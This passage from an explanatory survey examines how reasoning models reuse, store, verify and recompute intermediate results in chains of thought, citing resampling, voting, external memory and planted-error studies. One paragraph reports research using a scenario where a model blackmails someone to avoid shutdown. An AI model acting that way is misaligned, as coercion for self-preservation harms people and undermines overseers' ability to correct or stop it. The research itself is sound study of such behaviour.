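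The test's weak point is σ, which Paleka and colleagues chose as a setting, leaving the measurement of a forecaster's actual noise to future work. A forecaster with twice the assumed noise and no other fault would fail about 20% of the negation checks instead of 1%, while a very steady forecaster could contradict itself systematically by a few points and still pass. For repeated sub-steps, a tester can measure the noise by running the identical prompt many times. The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy, because a model writing Saturday's line already has Friday's line in its context, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately.

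### Resampling from the middle of a chain

To study a step inside a chain of thought, researchers keep the text up to a chosen point and let the model generate the rest many times. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They picked problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

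For each sentence *S* they ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that stopped just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence *T* in its place. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

*A* is the final answer when *S* stays, and *A′* is the final answer when the model replaces it. The condition *T* ≉ *S* restricts the comparison to runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If 90% of runs reach the right total with the original sentence and 60% with a replacement, and there is only one wrong total, the importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

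Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than sentences that carried out a computation. In a problem about a base-16 number, for instance, a sentence that started a new calculation sharply raised the share of correct runs. Computations mattered most under an older method, in which the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. The two methods probably give different results because a plan often determines which computation comes next. If the researchers cut the computation, the model writes it again.

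This limits what the measure can show about a result like 17 × 24 = 408. If nearly all the replacement sentences also contain 408, few runs are left to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten differ. Their test for a difference in meaning is also a poor fit for arithmetic, because it scores how similar two sentences are, and "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 398" would probably count as nearly the same. Comparing the numbers themselves is better for a repeated sub-step.

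Du and colleagues also criticise the divergence because it doesn't show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely, and because shifts among irrelevant wrong answers can inflate it. They instead measure a step's advantage, the change in the probability of a chosen final answer when the model adds the step. In one geometry problem, two sentences of self-checking looked equally important, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the model's correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. With 50 runs per step, only about 2% of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed the probability by clearly more than 0.1.

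A step can also be logically necessary but have no advantage, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. The theatre's takings depend on the product 17 × 24, but if the model gets 408 in every run, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the right total. Low importance is therefore not evidence that later steps don't use the number.

### Removed content that comes back

Macar and colleagues repeatedly remove content that the model writes again. They resample from the target sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample from there, continuing until the content no longer appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears later in the chain.

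Their main experiments use a scenario in which a model might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. A product that later steps need seems likely to behave like the plans, because a model that still has to work out Saturday's takings has a reason to calculate 408 again.

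Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of inserting a sentence into a chain. They either wrote it themselves or sampled candidates from the model at that point and kept one with the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences hardly changed the outcome, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail. Their explanation is that a handwritten sentence is often one the model would have been unlikely to write there, so the model continues as before or quickly overrides it.

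The contrast was much less clear on MATH problems. Macar and colleagues checked whether the text around each insertion changed course, and scored the size of the local effect from 0 to 5.

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Change of plan | Average effect (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 |
| Sampled from the model | 32.3% | 55.1% | 3.84 |

Handwritten sentences had some effect more often than the model's own sentences did, but the model's own sentences had a slightly larger effect on average. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The insertions they describe expressed doubts, questions and alternatives, and none was a wrong number, so the results don't show what a model would do with a handwritten 398 in Friday's line.

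The model reads only text, so a typed "17 × 24 = 398" is no different from the same characters written by the model at the same point. As a precaution, a tester can plant only errors the model might plausibly have written. To find one, the tester can run the chain many times up to Friday's line, note which wrong products appear, and use one of those. If 398 never appears in several hundred runs, the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how it handles its own mistakes.

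### A three-condition test for a repeated sub-step

These methods can be combined into a test of whether the earlier result affects the later one. The tester collects many answers to the same sub-step in each of three conditions:

- In a fresh context, the model sees only "What is 17 × 24?"
- In the chain with the earlier result visible, the model continues from the start of Saturday's calculation and can read Friday's 408.
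- In the chain with the earlier result removed, the model continues from the same place after the tester has taken 408 out of the text.

The answer to record is the number of seats, not the final total. If the model writes only that Saturday's audience was 350, adding the 58 empty seats gives the number of seats it must have used, provided it subtracted correctly. A final answer can stay the same even when one step changes. Du and colleagues found that in 61% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, the chance of reaching the correct answer stayed above 50% from the first step to the last.

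The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | 408 | 398 | 388 | Self-agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.665 |
| Chain, result removed | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.485 |
| Chain, result visible | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.961 |

By the formula above, the visible and removed conditions differ by 0.13, so the earlier result has a clear effect. The fresh and removed conditions differ by 0.04, so the rest of the chain also matters. The surrounding text lowers the multiplication's accuracy by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, and the visible result raises it by 38 points, to 98%. A tester who compared only the fresh and visible conditions would see accuracy rise from 80% to 98%, conclude that the chain helps, and miss the drop caused by the surrounding text.

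If all three conditions give 408 nearly every time, the test can't distinguish copying the number from multiplying correctly each time. A strong current model would probably produce this result with a product as easy as this one. The sub-step has to be hard enough for the model to get it wrong fairly often, which is also why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model sometimes failed.

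Deleting the result from Friday's line isn't enough, because the line also contains the takings of 4,080 dollars, and dividing by the ticket price gives 408 again. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem with deleting single steps, because chains of thought are so redundant that the model can often recover the answer from other steps. The tester therefore has to remove everything that lets the model recover the number and check that the model doesn't write it again before reaching Saturday's line. A control run, with a deletion of the same size elsewhere in the chain, would show how much the gap itself affects the model.

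Three conditions allow three comparisons, which increases the risk of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to compensate raises the requirement from about 80 runs per condition to about 105, or about 315 runs in total for a single sub-step. The tester also needs to read and edit the chain, which is possible with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but not with models whose providers hide the raw reasoning.

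### Reliability in a single use

One objection is that a user gets a single answer, which can contradict itself even when the distributions match. Suppose the model works out the number of seats separately for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, each time with the fresh-context probabilities in the table. The three distributions are identical, so the difference between them is zero. But all three numbers match in only 0.80³ + 0.15³ + 0.05³, or about 52%, of runs, so the answer contradicts itself nearly half the time.

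This is a good objection to defining consistency only as equality of distributions. A tester should also report the self-agreement rate, which shows how widely the answers scatter. A high rate does not guarantee accuracy, but the rate does set an upper limit on accuracy that the tester can calculate without knowing the correct answer. If the rate is *s*, the probability of the most common answer lies between *s* and √*s*. At 0.665, that probability is between 66.5% and 81.5%, so the model can't be right more than 81.5% of the time.

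Making answers consistent also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its predictions until logically related ones were consistent. It did better on the consistency checks they had optimised for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

A stable distribution does make it possible to average out the noise. If 408 has a probability of 0.80, it wins a majority vote among five runs at least 94% of the time. With a separate vote for each day, all three numbers are right about 84% of the time, compared with 51% without voting. Voting once and using the winner on all three days would take less computation and keep the full 94%, but the system would then have to store the number and pass it to every later step.

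## The view that intermediate results should be stored and checked outside the model

A system that stores the number of seats and supplies it to every later step doesn't need the model to give the same answer twice. Programmers similarly make a routine practice of computing a value once, assigning it to a variable and using the variable from then on. A program can also save the results of earlier function calls and look them up instead of computing them again, a technique called memoization.

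On this view, efforts to make the model itself consistent target the wrong component. For plain arithmetic, the surrounding system can use a calculator, so the model only has to specify the right calculation. A stored result can also be inspected, unlike one that exists only inside the network.

### One result used five times

Suppose a calculation uses the same result five times, and the model gets it right with probability 0.9 whenever it works it out. If the errors are independent, the choice of method makes a large difference:

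| Method | Computations | All five uses right | All five uses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the result out at each use | 5 | 59% | 59% |
| Work it out once and store it | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| Work it out five times and store the majority answer | 5 | 99% | 100% |

The first figure is 0.9⁵. The last is the probability that at least three of five answers are right:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.9^{j}\,0.1^{5-j} = 0.991$$

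The 100% figures assume that every later step really uses the stored value.

Storing a single result makes its uses consistent but no more accurate on average. With either storage or recomputation, an average of 4.5 of the five uses are right. Recomputation produces errors in 41% of runs, usually in one or two uses, while storage makes all five uses wrong in 10% of runs. If the final answer needs all five to be right, storage is clearly better. If the five uses are price quotes for five customers, the expected number of wrong quotes is the same, but storage adds a 10% chance that every customer gets a wrong quote.

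When a system reuses a stored result instead of recomputing it, the reader also no longer gets the warning of seeing answers disagree. The result therefore has to be checked before the system stores it.

Voting is one such check, and it takes no more computations than recomputing the result at every use. But the 99% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the model always gets the same one in ten products wrong and the rest right, all three methods are right 90% of the time, so the extra computations don't improve accuracy.

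### Retrying until a check passes

Other checks apply to one candidate at a time. The system might divide 408 by 24 to see whether it gets 17, run a test on a piece of code, or ask another model to review a step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that works with any check of this kind. The model generates a candidate for the next step from the results stored so far. If the candidate passes the check, the system stores it and moves on. Otherwise, the system discards it and the model tries again from the same stored results. After a fixed number of failures at one step, the task ends without an answer.

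Storing intermediate results outside the model is attractive because a late failure doesn't erase earlier work. Suppose a task has two sub-steps, and the model gets each right half the time. If it attempts the whole task four times, it has a 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, chance of getting both right in the same attempt. If it attempts each sub-step four times separately, it has a (1 − 0.5⁴)², or 88%, chance of getting each right at least once. The model does the same amount of work either way, but the higher figure is useful only if the system can tell which answers to keep.

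Liu and colleagues prove that the loop gets every step right with probability at least

$$\big[(1-\rho^{R})(1-\alpha)\big]^{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of steps and *R* is the maximum number of attempts at each. If all the stored results so far are correct, ρ is the highest probability that the check rejects a candidate, and α is the highest probability that an accepted candidate is wrong. The check rejects all *R* attempts with probability at most ρ^R, so the step produces a result with probability at least 1 − ρ^R, and that result is right with probability at least 1 − α. Multiplying over *N* steps gives the bound. The steps may influence one another, but the attempts at a single step must be independent, so the theorem does not cover a loop that shows the model its rejected attempts or tells it what was wrong with them.

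Liu and colleagues give an example with hypothetical probabilities. A task has 100 steps, with up to 12 attempts at each. The check rejects half of all candidates, and at most 0.02% of those it accepts are wrong. The bound then exceeds 0.956. The system has to allow for 1,200 attempts, but the expected total is below 200 because a step takes fewer than two on average. This average assumes that the check still rejects only half the candidates after accepting a wrong result. If a wrong result can make later steps arbitrarily hard to pass, their general formula limits the expected total to about 880.

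### Why retries don't make accepted results more accurate

*R* appears in only one of the two factors. If *w* is the probability that a single attempt produces a wrong candidate that passes, the error rate among accepted results at a step with rejection probability ρ is

$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1-\rho}$$

whatever the number of attempts. Further attempts give right and wrong candidates more chances to pass, in the same proportion as before.

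For example, suppose the model gets a step right 80% of the time, and the check passes 95% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. One attempt then stores a correct result with probability 0.76, a wrong one with probability 0.02, and nothing with probability 0.22. With twelve attempts, the step will almost certainly produce a stored result. But 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%, of stored results are still wrong, so the chance that all results are correct over 100 steps is about 7%.

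For a 95% chance of success over 100 steps, the error rate α among accepted results must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about one in 1,950. A system that can find and repair earlier mistakes might tolerate a higher rate, but the basic loop cannot go back to correct them.

A stricter check can reach this level. If the same candidate must pass three independent checks of the quality described above, the error rate among accepted results falls to 0.03%, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 97%. But again, the checks may not be independent. If the 10% of wrong candidates that pass do so because all three checks miss the same errors, the error rate stays near 2.8%. This is slightly worse than with one check, because the extra checks reject some right answers but no additional wrong ones.

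Longer chains need more checks per step. Liu and colleagues show that requiring a candidate to pass every check then takes a lot of computation, because a correct candidate becomes more likely to fail at least one. Accepting a candidate that passes most of its checks avoids this, provided each check passes more than half of the correct candidates and fewer than half of the incorrect ones.

### The 36.2%, 57.2% and 58.3% results

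Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on 250 pairs of competition mathematics problems. In the main procedure, a model wrote eight answers to the first problem, the system kept up to four, and the model then attempted the second problem once for each answer kept. Averaged over four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing from the first problem, 57.2% when it contained an answer to the first problem, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning.

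The second problem never needed the first answer, so the 21-point difference does not show a benefit from storing a result. In one pair, the first problem asks how many tens digits make a two-digit number ending in 6 a perfect square. The answer, 2, does not help with the second problem, which asks for the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. The version with the first answer included a statement that question 2 was a different problem and an instruction to think step by step. The other version contained only the question, followed by "Answer:". The step-by-step instruction may well account for much of the gap. Liu and colleagues treat the result as a comparison of whole prompts and don't attribute it to the stored answer.

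The experiments didn't test the theorem either. When no first answer met the selection rule, the system kept the first few candidates and carried on, whereas the loop in the proof would have stopped. The score also counted any correct answer to the second problem, even if the first answer was wrong. Success on the second problem was almost the same whether the first answer was chosen by vote or with an answer key, differing by at most 1.6 points for each of the eight models tested. This isn't evidence that voting finds the right first answer, because a wrong one doesn't necessarily lower the score.

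A more informative experiment would use a second problem that depends on the first, keep the instructions identical, and vary only whether the stored answer is right, wrong or missing.

### Voting on each of a million steps

Unlike retrying, voting becomes more accurate with more samples, because the system compares the answers instead of keeping the first one that passes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

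The MAKER system makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system samples answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. It then stores the winning position and puts it in the next request. No request contains the working from earlier steps, so confused reasoning in an early step can't spread through a long context.

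If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^{k}}{p^{k}+(1-p)^{k}}$$

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, which is the order of magnitude that Meyerson and colleagues report for short responses. Without voting, the chance of completing a million moves is practically zero. Requiring a two-vote lead raises it to about 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. They used a three-vote lead with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, and the system made every move correctly.

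The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total number of votes grows roughly as *s* ln *s*. Most steps in the run needed no more than three votes.

Like any majority vote, the rule works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues' formula treats the worst case, in which one wrong answer gets all the remaining probability, so *p* has to be above 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% when it is ten. The condition has to hold at every step, so a low average error rate isn't enough. A model that is right on 99.9% of moves but usually makes the same mistake on one particular position will probably fail there.

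In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common. In the full run, however, a few positions had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these correlated errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose to around 10% in responses beyond about 700 tokens.

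The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and under that strategy each position has exactly one right move. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle. Their result shows that voting can keep a long sequence of stored results accurate when a task already comes in small pieces with definite answers. It provides little evidence about tasks that someone first has to divide up.

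### Letting the model read and write a store

In the loop and in MAKER, the surrounding system controls what is kept, but a model can also learn to manage its own results. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to mark where a sub-calculation begins and where its answer begins and ends. Software then deletes the working and leaves the answer in the context. On a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners, this reduced the longest context needed from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. A model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of the puzzles this way, compared with 25% using an ordinary chain of thought.

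PENCIL saves space but has no table of past results. When a larger calculation ends, the software also deletes the smaller answers inside it. If another part of the problem needs one of them, the model has to work it out again.

In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) added such a table to a system named RCMEM. The model can write a result to a numbered place outside its context and read it back later. They tested it on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. A step-by-step solution repeats many sub-steps, such as finding the best choice from the last four items with 9 kilograms to spare. Storing the results limits the number of sub-steps to at most the number of items times the weight limit, whereas without storage the work can double with each extra item.

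For a model with 25.2 million parameters and a context of 512 tokens, the results were:

| Items | Accuracy, PENCIL | Accuracy, RCMEM | Seconds, PENCIL | Seconds, RCMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 98% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 91% | 98% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 97% | 24.6 | 10.2 |

The store slowed the model down on small problems but cut its time by more than half on the largest. On a shortest-path problem, where the standard method repeats no work, RCMEM took about three times as long as PENCIL.

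RCMEM's training texts were also shorter on large problems, which might have explained its better accuracy. To test this, Sung and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same texts but disabled the store, so the model had to produce each value itself. On ten items it got 64% right, compared with 92% with the store working, so the stored values contributed to the accuracy.

A badly managed store can be worse than none. The smallest model sometimes tried to read locations it had never written to. On problems with six items, it scored 58% without a store, 28% when the system allowed those reads, and 68% when the system cancelled them and made the model calculate the value instead. The system checked only whether an entry existed, not whether its value was correct, so one wrong entry could spoil every later step that read it.

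These models are tiny, and they learned from program-generated solutions with every read and write already marked. It isn't clear how well the training would work for problems where nobody can say in advance which results should be stored.

### Stores in the text and in program variables

Intermediate results can also be stored inside the context. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) studied planning puzzles in which a model tries out moves and backtracks in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*. The models often lost track of the current position because they had to work it out again after every move. The paper's prompting method, AoT+, uses examples that restate the whole position at intervals and label it, so that the model can return to it later.

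On a block-stacking puzzle, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems with AoT+ and 45% with the earlier version of the method. On a delivery-planning task, it solved 80% and 24%. The restatements increased token use only slightly, from about 1,930 to 2,070 per block-stacking problem. A rival method with an external checker also solved 82% of the block-stacking problems but used about 6,450 tokens per problem.

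This counts against the claim that results belong outside the model, since a clearly labelled copy in the text did as well as an external check with a third of the tokens. But GPT-4 is far behind current models, and AoT+ also used different worked examples, so the restatements may not account for the whole gain. Nothing checks the restated positions, so if the model restates one wrongly, later moves start from the wrong place. Errors in the context may also make further errors more likely, an effect known as self-conditioning.

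Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models a Python environment in which they can save results in variables and write code that calls a model on parts of a problem. For the theatre, a model could write `seats = 17 * 24` and use `seats` in the calculation for each day. Python would multiply correctly and all three days would use the same seat count, but that count would be wrong if the model wrote `17 * 42` by mistake.

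Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems on its own, 50.6% with the environment, and 65.6% when it was also given hints on how to divide them. In mathematics, however, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% with the environment alone, and rose to 32.0% only with the hints. Storing results evidently helped little when the model divided the problem badly.

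The extra calls can also raise costs. On a separate test that required combining information from a long document, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56%, but the average cost per task rose from $0.14 to $0.43. A few runs where the system has difficulty finding an answer can raise the average considerably.

### Recomputing only what changed

Stored results can go out of date. If the theatre removes a row, the number of seats falls to 16 × 24 = 384, and every figure that used 408 has to change. If only the ticket price changes, 408 is still correct and only the takings need recalculating. A system can handle both cases with a dependency graph, which records which results depend on which others.

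Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, describe a system of this kind for documents that a language model writes in stages. Each stage has an identifier:

$$k_v = h\big(\sigma_v,\ x_v,\ \{k_u : u \in \mathrm{pred}(v)\}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the specification of stage *v*, $x_v$ are its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identifiers of the stages it directly depends on. The hash function *h* turns these into a short code that identifies the stage. If the code is the same as before, the system reuses the stored output exactly; otherwise it runs the stage again. Because each code depends on the codes of earlier stages, a change causes every stage that depends on it to run again, and no others.

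The Rosens tested this with GPT-5.2 on a policy memo about expanding remote medical appointments. In one task, they updated material on staff recruitment that had no bearing on the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in all three runs, using 382 input tokens and about 8 seconds. Two ordinary set-ups, which gave the model the old memo and the current sources, rewrote the memo every time, using about 11,700 input tokens and 34 to 55 seconds. In five of these six runs, the rewrite added irrelevant recruitment material.

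In the other task, the Rosens changed the criteria for the recommendation partway through. All the systems included the new requirement in the final memo. The graph system scored 1.00 for consistency between the memo and the intermediate documents, while the ordinary set-ups scored 0.50. But the graph system took 74 seconds instead of 31 to 39, because it had to rerun the later stages one after another.

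The experiment had only two tasks, with three runs of each, so it is closer to a demonstration than a measurement. Both researchers work for ThruWire, the company behind the paper. The ordinary set-ups didn't receive the dependency graph, so the experiment can't show whether a model with the same information would have left the memo alone. The memo's perfect preservation in the first task follows almost directly from the design, since the system restores the stored memo instead of asking the model for a new one.

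The identifiers track changes in inputs, so they don't detect a result that was wrong when it was stored. If the model stored 398 for 17 × 24, the inputs and the code stay the same, and the system keeps supplying 398. Once someone finds and corrects the stored error, the graph shows exactly which later results to redo.

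## Whether later steps use the result that was written

Storing 408 and putting it in the context helps only if the model uses it in Saturday's line. To test this, researchers change a number the model has written, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. In the theatre problem, a tester could change the number of seats in Friday's line from 408 to 398 and the takings from 4,080 to 3,980 dollars to match. Since 58 seats were empty on Saturday, an audience of 340 would show that the model used the changed number, and 350 would show that it used the original.

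| What the model writes for Saturday | Seats used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 398 | The model reused the written number. |
| 350 | 408 | The model recomputed the product, or copied it from somewhere the tester overlooked. |
| "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408", then 350 | 408 | The model recomputed the product and compared it with the written number. |
| 345 | 403 | The model made a new mistake, or the edit disrupted its reasoning. |

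These explanations aren't certain. A model that multiplies badly might get 398 without using Friday's line, so the tester needs to know how often fresh runs produce 398. If the model answers 350 without comment, that doesn't prove it normally ignores Friday's line either, because it might copy the number when it is right and recompute only when something looks wrong.

### Early experiments with planted mistakes

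Tests of this kind date back to at least 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain of thought to contain a mistake. The assistant then rewrote the rest of the chain and chose an answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and picked 4.67% because 6% wasn't among the options.

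Averaged over the positions of the mistake, the final answer changed roughly 52% of the time on algebra problems but only 7% on easy science questions. The 52% probably overstates the effect of the mistakes. The assistant sampled its chains at a temperature of 0.8 and got only 43% of the algebra problems right, so rewriting part of a chain would have changed many answers even without a mistake.

The assistant scored 96% on the science questions with or without a chain of thought, but 28% on the algebra problems without one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. Consistent with this, adding a chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, larger models also depended less on the chain, and every model depended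 less on it when the sums were easier.

### A model trained to calculate in steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication, with every digit and carry written out, and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Without written steps, the model had trouble with multiplications as small as three digits by three, but with them it was almost always right, even when the researchers reduced the chain to numbers and symbols.

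The grid task is a good example of a repeated intermediate result. The model fills in the best total for reaching each cell, using dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by building on stored answers to smaller ones:

$$T_{i,j} = \max(T_{i-1,j},\ T_{i,j-1}) + w_{i,j}$$

Here $w_{i,j}$ is the number in the cell, and the two earlier totals are those of the cells above and to the left. Most totals are therefore used twice, for the cell to the right and the cell below. In one of the paper's example grids, the top row begins 15, 5, 59, 62, giving totals of 15, 20, 79 and 141. If a tester changes 79 to 72, the next total in the row should fall from 141 to 134. The total below the changed one should stay at 124, because the best route to that cell comes from the left. A tester therefore has to work out what effect the change should have before judging whether the model used the changed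 number.

Zhu, Wang and Sui changed one number in each problem, using multiplications of two four-digit numbers and four-by-four grids. They counted a success when the model gave the answer that the changed number should produce. For example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7 turned the model's result from 59,451 into 59,471. The model succeeded in 74% of the multiplications (7,383 of 9,999) and did better on the grids.

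Nearly half of the 2,616 failures (1,291) were shortcuts. In 7967 × 1000, for example, a changed carry altered the next digit as expected, but the model still gave the correct product, apparently because multiplying by 1 only requires copying the number. In another 767 cases the model added the partial products wrongly, and in 496 a partial product didn't match the digits above it. Only six failures came from copying a partial product wrongly into the final addition, so reuse itself was very reliable in this setting.

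The experiment shows that written numbers can work like variables in a program. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because the model tested learned from correct calculations in a fixed layout, with no examples of finding a mistake and going back to fix it.

### Two copies of the same number

General-purpose reasoning models behave differently, at least on easy sums. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put 256 chains into a standard format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", then changed a number and checked the model's next result. On average over five steps, the model followed the changed number only 39.3% of the time.

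This doesn't mean that the written numbers hardly mattered. In the example, 511 appears twice before the model writes 541, and the effect of an edit depended on whether the two copies still agreed:

| Copies of 511 changed | Next result followed the change |
|---|---|
| First only | 9.4% |
| Second only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When both copies were 611, the model always continued from 611, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is plainly wrong. When the copies differed, it usually used the correct value, which it could probably work out from the numbers in the question. The same thing happened at the end of the chain, where the sum appears twice. Changing only the last copy never changed the answer given to the user, but changing both did so 99.2% of the time. A tester who alters only one of two copies of 408 may therefore conclude that the model recomputes the number, even though it would have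 reused the altered value if both copies had matched.

Kang and colleagues also changed a single number and let the model write the rest of the chain freely. Another language model sorted the 3,072 continuations into four groups:

- In 66.6%, the model openly corrected the error.
- In 11.7%, it carried the error through to a wrong final answer.
- In 15.7%, it added a step that cancelled the error. One continuation turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325.
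- In 6.0%, it carried the error through its working and then stated the correct sum anyway. One chain arrived at 601 and gave the sum as 901.

Two people labelled 60 of the continuations by hand and found more open corrections (73.3%) and fewer errors carried through (3.3%). The last two groups are the most informative, because the model evidently got the correct sum from somewhere other than the working it had just written.

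Editing a number can also change how much the model relies on it. In these models, attention determines how much the computation at each position draws on each earlier position. Kang and colleagues recorded the attention patterns from unedited runs and imposed them on edited ones. The model then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was left alone. Imposing patterns from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so replacing the attention patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase. An altered number seems to get less weight than the original would have, which is another reason, besides the problem with handwritten sentences, that edits can understate dependence.

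### Easy and hard sub-steps

A current model can easily recompute a sum of three-digit numbers. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the effect of a corrupted step changes as the task gets harder. They took reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, and had the model continue. On grade-school word problems, a changed number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time. On hard multi-step arithmetic, it did so 64.5% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

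The size of the error made little difference. The effects of adding 1 to a number and doubling it were within four percentage points of each other, so these models don't seem to have caught errors by noticing implausible numbers. The error's position mattered more. Across all kinds of edits, errors a quarter of the way through Gemma's chains spoiled 33.5% of the answers, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

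Any disturbance might disrupt a difficult calculation, so a wrong final answer doesn't prove that the model used the changed number. Edits made in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer is right, serve as a rough control. On the same arithmetic task, they produced wrong final answers only 18.6% of the time, so most of the 64.5% probably comes from the changed numbers.

The study provides much less evidence about how the models recovered. Jia and Mu used a language model to distinguish silent recoveries from open corrections, but the proportion of silent recoveries ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. The distinction between right and wrong final answers was far more stable, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they labelled.

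These results support the explanation Lanham and colleagues gave. A planted error usually spreads when the model can't easily get the number in another way, and often has no effect on the answer when it can. Models are therefore most likely to copy a wrong intermediate result on the problems where they are also most likely to produce one.

### Errors planted in reasoning models

Reasoning models recover more often. Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Planted errors spoiled 5.1% of its answers on grade-school problems and 16.8% on a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. On the mixed set, they spoiled 40.9% of Gemma's answers. But Jia and Mu edited the steps that the DeepSeek model writes after its long chain of thought, so if the chain was still in the context, the model could have copied the correct number from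 it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided this problem by editing the long chain itself. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine could solve, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. A different model added a wrong step or a false mathematical statement, and the original model then continued eight times. Recovery meant that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

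Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after as many as five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them. Recovery seems to depend mainly on which model continues the chain. When the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B took over an edited chain from a weaker model, it recovered in 97–98% of cases. The smallest model recovered in only 65–68%, whichever model had written the chain.

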